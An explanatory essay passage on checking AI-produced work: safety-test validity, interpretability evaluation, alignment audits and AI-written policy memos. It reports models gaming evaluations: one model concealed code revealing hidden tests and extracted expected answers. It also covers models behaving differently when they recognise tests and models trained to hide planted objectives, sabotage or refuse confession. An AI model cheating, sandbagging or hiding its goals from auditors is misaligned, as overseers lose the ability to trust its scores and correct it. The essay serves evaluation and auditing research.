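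Even mathematics tests can contain many errors, though they should be easier to check because each problem has one right answer. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. A month later, after people had reviewed the problems, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* announced corrections to 135 problems and the removal of 12, together 42% of the original 350.

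These audits show that expert vetting misses a lot and that AI makes rechecking much less laborious. But they mostly covered individual items, which is the part of validity that can be settled by reading. An equally thorough audit of a deception test would find the mislabelled scenarios but might not address the problem with the log.

### Three time horizons for one model

A test with sound items can also fail to give a clear result. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, its trial submissions contained concealed code that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

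| How METR treats detected cheating | Time horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| As success | Over 270 | Not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, though all three come from the same runs. Which one is right depends on what the time horizon is supposed to mean, and more computing can't settle that. A model that cheats might also have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for exploiting a flaw in the test instead of for the skill the test is meant to measure.

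The small number of long tasks adds to the uncertainty. Only five of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, and excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, but based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend.

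METR is only a partly independent check on OpenAI, because it worked under a confidentiality agreement and OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says it didn't change any conclusions as a result, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### When a model recognises the test

A behavioural test predicts little if the model detects it and behaves differently as a result. Petri's transcripts contain many clues that the conversation is a test. Some messages were dated 2024, but the model had been trained on later text, so it could detect that the conversation wasn't live. The simulated users also wrote "curious" 233 times as often as real people do.

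Suppose a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and otherwise behaves as it would in real use. If it recognises a share *r* of the tests, then

$$\text{real rate}=\frac{\text{measured rate}}{1-r}$$

If a model recognises half of the tests and never deceives in those, a measured deception rate of 2% means a real rate of 4%. If it recognises nine in ten, the real rate is 20%. Researchers don't know what share of tests a model recognises. They can count how often it mentions in its reasoning that it may be in a test, but it could also recognise a test without mentioning it.

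Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports two changes that made the scenarios more realistic. Researchers rewrote the instructions, and a second model sent back anything implausible that the auditor wrote. Together, the changes cut Claude models' stated awareness of the test by a median of 47.3%. The rate of misaligned behaviour stayed about the same for most of the models, which suggests that recognising the test hadn't distorted the scores much. The result doesn't show what happens when a model recognises a test without saying so.

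Making the traps less obvious also caused a new problem. The researchers had moved the opportunity to misbehave later in the conversation and surrounded it with dull material. Some models then took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, but the transcripts suggested that they had missed the opportunity. Somebody who saw only the lower score would have thought these models safer. Fixing one part of a test's validity can damage another, so people have to repeat some checks after each revision.

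Some clues that a conversation is a test come from the scenario being tested, so they can't be removed without removing the test. Anthropic gave the auditor real system prompts, tools and codebases, then showed an AI judge a test transcript next to a real one. In scenarios that tempt a model to cheat at its task, the judge mistook the test for the real conversation 32.8% of the time, up from 4.6%. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would be wrong 50% of the time. In the most extreme scenarios, the situation became the main clue, because models rarely face such temptations in ordinary work.

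METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation. It finds the model's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because this suggests that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour. If later models misbehave much less, METR might worry more, since they may have learned to avoid detection. METR says an ordinary pre-release test cannot rule this out, because that would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

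### Who should design the tests

Leike's view supports having AI write the tests and search them for faults, while people confirm the faults it finds. The FrontierMath review is good evidence for this, since AI helped find errors that experts had left in. Researchers could check the approach fairly by planting shared flaws, such as the message hidden in the log, in otherwise sound tests, and giving reviewers AI critics and ten hours per test. If the reviewers missed most of the flaws, Leike would have to accept that reviewing safety tests isn't yet reliable enough for people to delegate their design.

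Bowkis and colleagues consider "measuring what you care about" one of the two most important hard-to-supervise tasks in alignment. They expect the number of properties that need testing to grow, because more capable models can misbehave in more ways. Evidence against their view would have to come from real use. Researchers could rank a group of models with AI-written and human-written tests, record both rankings, and wait to see which models cause serious problems. If the AI-written tests predicted those problems as well as the human-written ones did, there would be much less reason to keep people in charge of test design. However, this comparison would leave out failures that nobody notices in use.

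Carlsmith's view suggests that AI could do much of the work of checking agreement, independence and prediction, because experiments can test these parts of validity, though prediction takes longer. Deciding what counts as deception is conceptual work, and Cotton-Barratt puts the design of metrics in the same category. But it isn't clear how much the choice of definition affects the results. Ten experts could each write a definition of deception, have AI build a test from it, and run all ten tests on the same models. At the speed Gupta and colleagues report, this might take a few weeks. If the tests ranked the models in nearly the same order, teams could stop arguing about definitions and delegate most of the design to AI. If the orders differed, someone would have to decide which kind of deception matters for the release before looking at any scores.

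## Interpretability: can an explanation be tested more cheaply than it is found?

Models sometimes recognise that they are in a test, so researchers would like to look for deception inside a model instead of waiting for it to lie. Interpretability research often rests on claims of the form "this internal feature represents X". The simplest kind of feature is a single artificial neuron, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore often train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites a model's internal state as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary:

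$$h\approx b+\sum_f z_f\,d_f$$

Here *h* is the list of numbers the model computes at one layer for one token (a word or part of a word), and *b* is a constant. Each feature *f* has a direction *d*<sub>f</sub> and an activity *z*<sub>f</sub>, which is zero for nearly all features on any given token.

Suppose somebody claims that one of these features represents Portuguese. This could mean that the feature is active on Portuguese text and inactive on everything else, including English text about Portugal. It could also mean that the model uses the feature, so that turning it up makes the model write Portuguese. Or it could mean that the model has no other way of representing Portuguese. Few people would care about that last claim for a language, but a developer who hopes to catch lies by watching a "deception" feature needs it to be true, because otherwise the model might lie while the feature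 is inactive.

### Predicting when a feature is active

In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* described a way to automate the simplest check. The paper, co-written by Leike, presented the method as part of automating alignment research. GPT-4 read passages on which a neuron in the much smaller GPT-2 was most active and wrote a short explanation. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activity from the explanation alone. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

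OpenAI scored explanations for all 307,200 neurons. Only about 1,000 explanations, or 0.33% according to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), scored 0.8 or more. OpenAI acknowledged that most explanations scored poorly, that GPT-4's explanations were worse than human ones, and that most of the well-explained neurons weren't very interesting.

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) found that SAE features are easier to explain than neurons. They also found quicker ways to score the explanations. In "detection", a model reads an explanation and guesses which passages activate the feature. In "fuzzing", it judges whether the words marked in a passage are the ones that activate the feature. The table gives their cost estimates, scaled to a million features with 100 passages each. Every row uses an open Llama model except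 the second, which uses a small model that compares texts.

| Step | Cost per million features |
|---|---|
| Write the explanations | $200 |
| Score by similarity between explanation and passage | $500 |
| Score by detection | $5,900 |
| Score by fuzzing | $6,800 |
| Score by predicting activity, faster version | $36,000 |
| Score by predicting activity, one token at a time | $187,000 |

Scoring an explanation with detection and fuzzing costs about 30 times as much as writing it. Leike expects the opposite, but the difference hardly matters in practice because both steps cost less than a cent per feature and need almost no human time. The scores also agree fairly well with human judgement. Human ratings of 81 explanations had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores and 0.59 with detection scores.

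### Cases that the explanation misses

An explanation can fit the passages it was written from and fail on others. Paulo and colleagues found that explanations written from a feature's most active passages tended to be too narrow and missed many passages on which the feature was only weakly active. Explanations written from a wider sample were sometimes too vague. Scoring an explanation on only the most active passages won't show that it is too narrow.

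One remedy is to look for counterexamples. OpenAI raised its explanation scores by having GPT-4 generate possible counterexamples and revise the explanation after seeing how the neuron responded. This takes little human time, but it can find only the kinds of exception GPT-4 generates.

The mix of passages in the test matters too. A typical SAE feature is active in fewer than one passage in 10,000, so Paulo and colleagues compared explanation methods on equal numbers of active and inactive passages. Suppose, for illustration, that a "deception" feature is active in exactly one passage in 10,000. Its explanation fits 95% of the active passages and 5% of the inactive ones, so it is right 95% of the time on the balanced test. In ordinary text, the share of passages fitting the explanation that actually activate the feature is

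$$\frac{0.95\times 0.0001}{0.95\times 0.0001+0.05\times 0.9999}\approx 0.002$$

or about one in 500. The scorer may have misjudged some of the other 499. But if most of them really are deceptive, a monitor watching this feature would miss nearly all the deception, despite the excellent score.

### Changing the feature

A feature can be active whenever a model writes Portuguese without helping to produce the Portuguese. Researchers can test whether it helps by adding the feature's direction to the model's internal state and seeing what the model writes. This takes a few extra runs of the model and a judge, usually another AI, for the results.

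Paulo and colleagues found one feature that made a model write words related to reputation, although no simple description fitted the text that activated it. Among the features they tested, those with lower fuzzing scores tended to have slightly more explainable effects on output. A good score on one test therefore doesn't show that a feature would score well on the other.

Interventions can also mislead. In activation patching, a researcher copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another. For example, they might run a model on a positive film review and a negative one, copy part of the state from the negative run into the positive one, and measure how far the model's answer moves from "great" towards "terrible". Some methods learn which part to copy. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) show in *Whose Effect Is It?* that the learned part often moves the answer further than copying the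 whole state does. In one small model, a single learned direction just before the output moved it three times as far.

A part can have a larger effect than the whole if the rest pulls the other way. Let Δ be the difference between the two states, and let *w* be how strongly the answer responds to each number in the state. For small changes, copying everything moves the answer by *w*·Δ. Copying only the part along a direction *d* of length 1 moves it by (*w*·*d*)(*d*·Δ). Over a full set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to the whole:

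$$w\cdot\Delta=\sum_i (w\cdot d_i)(d_i\cdot\Delta)$$

Suppose a state has two numbers, with *w* = (2, −1) and Δ = (2, 3). Copying the first number changes the answer by 4 and copying the second changes it by −3, so copying both changes it by 1. A method that searches for large effects will pick the first number and make it look four times as important as the whole state.

Tanyel and Ayvaz removed most of the excess by changing only what the training rewarded. Learned directions also had effects at places in the network where copying the whole state had no significant effect. Researchers can guard against this by also copying the whole state, which requires no training. But a small effect from patching doesn't prove that a component is unimportant. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), which had earlier demonstrated an illusion of this kind, mentions work in which a backup component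 took over when researchers disabled the main one.

### Explaining networks that have learned nothing

If a method's explanations describe what a model has learned, the method should do much worse on a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random weights. In many cases, especially in larger models, the explanations scored about as well as those for trained models.

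The explanations may still have been accurate. Features in the random networks tended to respond to one word or a few, and a scorer can easily confirm an explanation like "active on the word 'return'". But that explanation describes the text rather than anything the model worked out. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words. The average score doesn't reflect this difference, so Heap and colleagues recommend also measuring how abstract the features are.

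Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the SAE rather than the model. Their partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of editing the model's knowledge, the partly random SAEs scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. These results weaken the case for treating such scores as proof that an SAE has found the model's real concepts. But one of the baselines allowed each direction to move as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. A direction of length 1 could then still have a learned component of length 0.6, so this baseline could still learn a lot.

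Other comparisons have come out better for SAEs. When Paulo and colleagues scored explanations by the effects of interventions, trained SAEs did clearly better than random ones. A random baseline therefore seems most useful for testing a score before anyone relies on it. Each of Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs had tens of thousands of features and took about 12 hours to train on one graphics processor, so the baseline adds a modest, fixed amount of compute to checking. Even when a method beats the baseline, its label for any particular feature may be wrong.

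### Agents as interpretability researchers

AI agents can now choose the features and design the experiments as well as write the explanations. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 20 concepts, such as Portuguese or tax filing, and asked them to find the best feature for each in a dictionary of 131,072. The agents wrote texts, saw which features responded, and submitted one feature per concept. Scoring was automatic and used expert-chosen features as a reference.

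The best agent scored 92.9 out of 100 on telling the concept apart from similar ones, and the experts' features scored 98.9. The gap was wider on steering the model's output towards the concept, where the best agent scored 31.5 and the experts' features 57.8. A feature counted as steering only if it did better than both no intervention and a random direction. The agents were much better at finding a feature that correlates with a concept than one that causes it to appear in the output, and they often misread their own measurements. A check that measured only the features' activity would have missed most of the gap between the agents and the experts.

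In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on a task closer to ordinary research. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, had to explain what each part of a circuit does. A circuit is a group of components that together perform a task, such as working out which person in a sentence receives a gift. Another AI compared the agent's explanations with those that human researchers had published for six circuits. The agent looked competitive, but Haklay and colleagues found several reasons to distrust this result.

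Some of the published explanations were doubtful. One described a component that attends to the previous word, but in a larger sample that word received the most attention only 42% of the time. Claude had also memorised at least one of the circuits and could list its components without running an experiment. When Haklay and colleagues replaced more and more of the experimental results with noise, the agent's accuracy eventually fell sharply, so it wasn't relying on memory alone. An AI that read a fixed set of results in one go did about as well as the agent that designed its own experiments. The comparison with published answers gave no credit for a better investigation.

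They also proposed a check that doesn't need a human answer. If two components do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change what the model does. For a circuit of 18 components, testing every pair on 40 examples with two kinds of swap takes 12,240 runs of a small model, which is very little computing. The experts' groupings did better on this test than random ones, and the agent's were usually in between. But the test can only check whether components belong together, so two components could pass it and both have the wrong description.

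Neither study had independent experts judge the agents' findings as research. The closest case is the personality project by Kirgis and colleagues, which the expert reviewers rejected mainly for its choice of traits and measures. None of the automatic checks above would have tested those choices.

### Finding what somebody has planted

Researchers can test auditors against a known answer by training a model to have a hidden problem and asking them to find it. In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in its reward. People can't repeat such a test once they know the answer. Later that year, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* introduced AI agents that do this kind of auditing, and researchers can restart them from scratch as often as they like.

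In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It submitted ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any was right.

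The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time when it could only chat with the model under investigation. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It had another AI write the openings of many texts, which the model then continued. Tools that examined the model's internals did worse than this one. SAEs gave little benefit overall, and a tool meant to make the model more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3%, partly because it produced confessions to faults the models didn't have.

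SAEs did help in some cases. For one model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, they raised the agent's successes from one to eight out of 16 runs, though three other tools raised them to 14 or 15. In another case, an SAE revealed features related to programming competitions in a model that cheated on coding tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis against the evidence is easy, but thinking of the right one is hard.

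This supports Leike's view, but the answer key made part of the checking artificially easy, because an AI could compare ten guesses with the planted behaviour in seconds. In an ordinary model, somebody would have to investigate all ten. If each took five hours, checking would take 50 hours per audit. At a 35.5% success rate, that is about 141 hours for every real problem found, or about 86 with the best tool.

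The success rate also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, probably because these models reproduced parts of those documents. For models that had learned it from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over chatting alone.

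Problems that arise naturally in training may be even harder to find than planted ones. Training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small part of it in ways that interpretability tools can often read, whereas a problem that develops over all of training might be more spread out. People also plant only behaviours they can already describe. But a natural problem might be easier to find if the model hasn't been trained to hide it.

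*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested a person working with an auditing agent, which is closer to how a company would check a model before release. The pair identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage it and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. This is encouraging, but the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal what they were doing, and five models is a very small sample. A method that caught only 37% of such models would still catch all three about 5% of the time.

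### Knowing when the search is complete

Korznikov and colleagues also ran a test with known features instead of known behaviours. They built artificial internal states from 3,200 features, some common and others very rare, and trained four designs of SAE to recover them. All four reproduced about 71% of the variation in the states, but three found only 7–9% of the features and the best found 43%. Nearly all the features they found were common ones. Real models may not be built this way, but if they are, an SAE would tend to miss rare features, such as one that matters only when a model has a chance to deceive.

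This is a much bigger problem for a safety claim than for a label. Checking whether a feature responds to Portuguese costs less than a cent, and testing whether it produces Portuguese costs a little more. But claiming that a model has no hidden goal requires knowing that the tools haven't missed one. In the cost model, *v* is tiny and *d* is fairly high for the label, but nobody knows *d* for the safety claim, and checking more labels won't reveal it.

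Leike could reply that AI critics will search for omissions too, and that people can confirm whatever the critics find. The audits partly support this, since agents found many behaviours that the models wouldn't disclose. Wentworth's objection about claims that cover every case still applies to audits that find nothing. Bowkis and colleagues would add that reassuring results from the same SAE all share its omissions. Carlsmith's view suggests measuring how often each method fails on planted problems, whose answers are known. Researchers would still have to argue about how closely those problems resemble natural ones.

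An experiment could test more directly than AuditBench does whether an audit has found everything. Each AuditBench model has exactly one planted behaviour, so an auditor can stop after finding it. Experimenters could instead plant between zero and three behaviours in each model, including some rare ones designed by another team. Auditors, who would not know the number, would search until they were satisfied, record their hours, and estimate the chance that they had missed something. If models that auditors called 95% likely to be clean were clean about 95% of the time, developers would have some reason to trust a negative result. If auditors usually stopped after finding the easiest behaviour, their report that nothing remained would be weak evidence, even if the behaviours they did find had been verified.

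## Governance analysis: how much of a policy paper can be checked without redoing it?

From 2028, Illinois will require a different kind of audit, in which outsiders examine an AI company's safety procedures instead of searching a model for hidden goals. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law, known by its bill number SB 315, in July 2026. Suppose an official in another state asks an AI whether her state should copy it. An hour later she has a 20-page memo with 60 citations, which an analyst would have needed about 40 hours to write. It includes these five claims:

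- From 2028, developers with over $500 million in revenue need an annual independent audit.
- The audits will cost $20 million a year in total.
- There is a 70% chance that at least one of the first audits will find a material deviation from the law.
- The audits will reduce the risk of a catastrophe.
- The state should pass the same law.

The official can confirm the first claim in minutes. She can't confirm the fourth by reading the law, however long she spends on it.

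### What the law requires

The date and revenue threshold match the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. But the audit requirement covers only companies that have also trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a retailer with $600 million in revenue and no such model is exempt. This condition is in the definitions, several pages before the audit paragraph, so a hurried reader could miss it.

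She should also check that she has the right version. LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, which tracks the bill's progress, lists four amendments that the Senate adopted on 21 May 2026 and none from the House, so the text the Senate passed appears to be the one that became law.

Relying on summaries is riskier. Hoodline's news story *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026) dates the start of the audits to the day the law takes effect, which is a year too early. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the right date, but its opening paragraph refers to "safety audits of frontier AI models". The law requires an audit of whether the developer complies with the law's rules on safety frameworks, as the article explains later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* correctly calls it a compliance audit, but dates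 the signing to 7 July, while Morrison Foerster gives 6 July.

An AI could repeat any of these mistakes and cite a real, relevant page for it. The signing date hardly matters to the official's decision, but the difference between auditing compliance and auditing safety matters a lot. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues more generally that a cited source must not only exist but also support the particular claim, in the right jurisdiction and on the right date.

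### How often citations hold up

Software can find most references that don't exist. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested ten models and research agents, most of them from 2025 or earlier. Between 3% and 13% of the web addresses these systems cited had probably never existed. When newer models could use a free link-checking tool and correct their own answers, the share of links confirmed dead fell below 1%.

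A cited source can exist and still not support the claim attached to it. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write cited reports and checked the citations against their sources. For the leading companies' models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to a relevant page, but the page supported the claim only 39% to 77% of the time. As the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from two to 150, accuracy on this last measure fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

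These scores may be somewhat harsh, because a claim failed if the AI judge was uncertain about it, and one citation at the end of a passage had to support every uncited sentence before it. Even at 77%, about 14 of the memo's 60 citations would fail. If the official checked ten at random, she would very probably find at least one bad citation. That would be a good reason to distrust the memo, but about 12 others would remain among the 50 she hadn't checked. Checking all 60 at five minutes each would take five hours.

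Even that wouldn't catch every problem, because each citation can be accurate while the conclusion goes further than the evidence. For example, the memo might cite several studies in which audits improved record-keeping at banks, then conclude that audits reduce risk. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call this "smoothing". They tested seven systems on four sets of research questions, and in every test at least 22% of the conclusions were materially stronger than the cited documents warranted. The share was 25–27% for GPT Sol 5.6, 45–54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85–93% for Gemini Deep Research. An AI judge produced these figures, so they are rough estimates. To find this kind of error, a reviewer has to read the sources together, which is much of the work of writing a literature review.

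AI checkers aren't yet reliable enough to take over from people. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), eight AI judges had F1 scores between 0.65 and 0.75 on whether a source supported a claim. F1 combines the share of supported claims that a judge recognises with the share of its approvals that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. In *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), Liu, Stammbach and Henderson planted citation errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5 caught 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 of 55% implies that only about 41% of its alarms were correct, so people would have to look at roughly three false alarms for every two real errors.

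Lawyers already know this problem well. A public tracker cited in *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) has recorded AI hallucinations in 2,203 court matters, 1,264 of them from 2026. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an annotator found that 66.9% of the models' references to court precedents were wrong or invented, compared with 14.8% of their references to statutes. The models made fewer such mistakes when they were given the text of the law, so the official could have less to check if she attached SB 315 to her request.

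### What Deloitte's readers noticed

In 2025, an outsider exposed errors of this kind in a report for the Australian government. The government had hired the consulting firm Deloitte, for A$440,000, to find out whether the computer system behind some of its welfare rules was working as intended. The 237-page report came out in July. Chris Rudge, who studies health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed more than a dozen made-up points attributed to his colleagues, according to Accounting Times. Fortune (2025) reported that he told journalists the report was "full of fabricated references".

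The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents released under FOI* contain the journalist's inquiry and the letters that followed. One legal scholar confirmed that two works attributed to her did not exist, although she had written blog posts with similar titles. Another citation gave a real article the wrong title. According to the journalist, the report used that article to justify a principle of software design, although the article argued against excessive conditions on welfare. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment, according to Newsday (2025).

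Deloitte acknowledged using AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a court case, and said this had probably contributed to the errors. The department complained that nobody had told it about the use of AI. It asked for the last instalment of the fee, A$97,587.11, back, and Deloitte agreed to a partial refund.

Flagging the nonexistent works with a script would have taken almost no effort. Rudge didn't need one because he knew what his colleagues had written, but a check like his works only if somebody with the right knowledge happens to read the report. Misuse of a real article is harder to catch, because the reader has to know the article or open it.

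Deloitte corrected the references and said that its findings and recommendations hadn't changed. This may be reasonable, since the review also involved analysing the system's code. But if the recommendations didn't depend on the references, the department would have learned little about whether the recommendations were right by checking every reference. Checking all 60 of the official's citations could be just as uninformative. She should start with the few that would change her decision if they were wrong.

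### Calculations

Suppose the memo's $20 million comes from multiplying ten developers by $2 million per audit (both figures are invented). The official can check the multiplication at a glance. Checking whether ten is reasonable takes longer, because the number depends on how many companies pass both the revenue and the computing thresholds. The price of an audit is even harder to estimate, since no company has yet had to buy one under this law.

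She can also rerun the calculation with her own inputs. Under the law, an incident is catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. For a catastrophe that would cost $1 billion, the audits pay for themselves if they lower its annual probability by two percentage points. For one that would cost $10 billion, 0.2 points is enough. An AI can produce hundreds of such variations in seconds, and a spreadsheet makes them easy to check, but none of them can show whether audits lower the probability.

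### Forecasts

The forecast about the first audits can eventually be checked against the auditors' reports. Each report must describe any material deviations from the law, and the developer must publish it, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. The result will probably be known by early 2029, which is too late if the official's state votes next spring.

A policy memo might contain only three forecasts, too few to show much about the AI's skill as a forecaster. Researchers often grade a forecast by its Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and lower is better. For events that happen 70% of the time, a perfect forecaster who says 70% will average 0.21, and one who always says 50% will average 0.25. But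 chance makes the scores vary so much from question to question that it takes about 84 independent questions for the expected gap to reach twice its standard error.

The official could instead look at the AI's record on other questions, which is process-focused checking. This is useful for forecasts that resolve within months, but a model released this year can't have a record of forecasting three years ahead, and by the time it has one, its developer will probably have replaced it. Researchers can test models on past events that their training data doesn't cover, but for a ten-year forecast they would need a model trained on no data from the last ten years. Asking several AIs doesn't help much, because different companies' models tend to make similar forecasting errors.

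Some forecasts can never be checked against an outcome. If a state passes a law and no catastrophe follows, nobody will observe what would have happened without the law. A forecaster's good record on questions about bills and company announcements is only weak evidence about their forecast of the law's effect, because they never get feedback on forecasts of that kind.

### Whether the audits would reduce risk

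The audits work only if an auditor finds a shortcoming that the developer would otherwise have left uncorrected, the developer corrects it, and the correction makes a catastrophe less likely. The text of the law provides some evidence about whether this will happen, but not enough to settle the question.

Each developer writes its own safety framework. The law lists ten topics that the framework must cover, including how the developer decides which capabilities are dangerous, but it doesn't say where the limits should be. The law firm Akerman compares this approach to securities law, because it doesn't give Illinois the power to declare a model good or bad. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass every audit. Audits might even encourage developers to promise less, but developers have to publish their frameworks and justify any material change, so people could notice if they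 did. The fines may be too small to matter much. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company the law treats as large.

The answer will be hard to learn from experience. The official can't compare Illinois with states that don't require audits, because the same few companies sell their models in all of these states. She could compare developers just above and just below the $500 million threshold, but there are too few of them and they differ in other ways.

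Catastrophes are rare, so a reviewer would learn almost nothing about whether audits work by waiting to see if one happens. If audits cut the annual chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%, the chance of ten years without one would rise from 82% to 90%. A quiet decade would therefore be only about 1.1 times as likely if audits worked as if they didn't.

The law will produce some data more frequently, since developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and auditors must describe deviations. But a fall in deviations could mean that developers have become more careful or that they have rewritten their frameworks in vaguer terms. To judge the memo's claim, the official has to work through these possibilities herself, though AI can help by suggesting them. Once somebody points out that developers write their own frameworks, for example, she can confirm it in the text within minutes.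 She still won't know whether the AI has missed something important, which is also a problem with Leike's AI critics in other fields.

### Judging the recommendation

Even if the audits reduce risk, the official has to weigh that benefit against their cost, the burden on companies, and other uses of the state's money. She can check whether the recommendation would change if she valued these things differently. If it stays the same under every set of values her colleagues hold, they don't need to agree on one. If it changes, she has to decide which values to apply, because checking the paper can't settle that.

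Carlsmith counts futurism and some political debate as conceptual research, where people can judge work only by thinking about it and rarely reach consensus. Cotton-Barratt expects macrostrategy, the study of the biggest questions about how to handle advanced AI, to be hard to automate for much the same reason.

Policymakers could reply that they have always had to act without consensus. They publish proposals and let opponents criticize them. A company that would have to pay for audits has good reason to look for errors in the cost estimate, and this takes little of the policymakers' time. They can ask a second team to rebuild an economic model with its own assumptions. They can also introduce a rule in stages. In Illinois, for example, the law takes effect in 2027, audits start in 2028, and from 2029 a state agency must report every year and recommend any changes.

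This is a strong reply for most regulation. In the cost model, introducing a rule in stages reduces *L*, because a mistaken rule may last two years instead of twenty. It leaves *d* unchanged, because it doesn't make anyone better at spotting a bad analysis. Staging helps much less when the rule is meant to prevent a rare disaster, since the disaster could come before anyone sees that the rule is inadequate. In Illinois, the agency's first report is due exactly a year after the audit requirement begins, so it can draw on one round of audits at most. Public comment may also miss errors, because opponents tend to look for the ones that hurt them, and a mistake that suits everybody who comments may go unchallenged.

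### Grading the whole document

Having experts read the memo and rate it would be quicker. Expert comparisons of AI and human policy analysis are scarce, but *Evaluating the Performance of LLMs in Drafting NIH Data Management Plans* (2026) describes one for a related kind of document. The US National Institutes of Health requires researchers to submit plans for storing and sharing their data. The 21 evaluators rated GPT's plans significantly higher than human-written samples from the agency, and only three recognised GPT's plan as AI-written.

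This is encouraging for documents with a standard format and known requirements. It is much weaker evidence about the SB 315 memo, because an evaluator can see whether a data plan covers the required topics but not whether an audit will prevent a disaster. The evaluators also judged only the written plans, not how well anyone managed data by following them.

AI can also help sort through large numbers of policy documents. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes an AI-based tool that measures how strongly AI policy proposals emphasize competing priorities. Its developers validated it by showing that several methods of text analysis gave similar results. An official could use such a tool to find proposals that neglect enforcement, but a proposal can discuss enforcement at length and still get it wrong.

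Detailed public accounts of how governance researchers review their own AI-assisted work are hard to find. The clearest rules are about citations. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that the State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. After the errors came to light in Australia, the department asked Deloitte to state publicly how it had verified its references. Neither measure requires anyone to check whether the conclusions follow.

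### What the official can hand over

The table gives invented times for each part of the 40-hour memo, on the assumption that the official corrects bad citations and sums as she finds them instead of discarding the memo and asking for another.

| Part | Analyst working alone (hours) | Official with the AI's memo (hours) | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal facts and citations | 14 | 5 | Opens the sources and compares them with the claims |
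| Calculations | 6 | 2 | Replaces the inputs and reruns them |
| Forecasts | 2 | 2 | Makes her own and records both |
| Effects of the law | 12 | 12 | Works through the argument from the beginning |
| Recommendation | 6 | 6 | Weighs the options herself |
| **Total** | **40** | **27** | |

Including an hour to write the request, the memo takes 28 hours instead of 40. All the saving comes from the facts and calculations. She would have saved more than half her time if she had asked only for a comparison of what the laws in Illinois, California and New York require. A request that asked only whether audits make AI safer would have saved her almost no time, unless she accepted the answer without checking it.

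She could also write down how she thinks the audits might fail before she opens the memo. If she reads the memo first, its argument may shape what she thinks of, and she will probably look for faults in the reasons it gives rather than for reasons it leaves out. Writing her own account first takes no extra time, since she has to work through the argument anyway.

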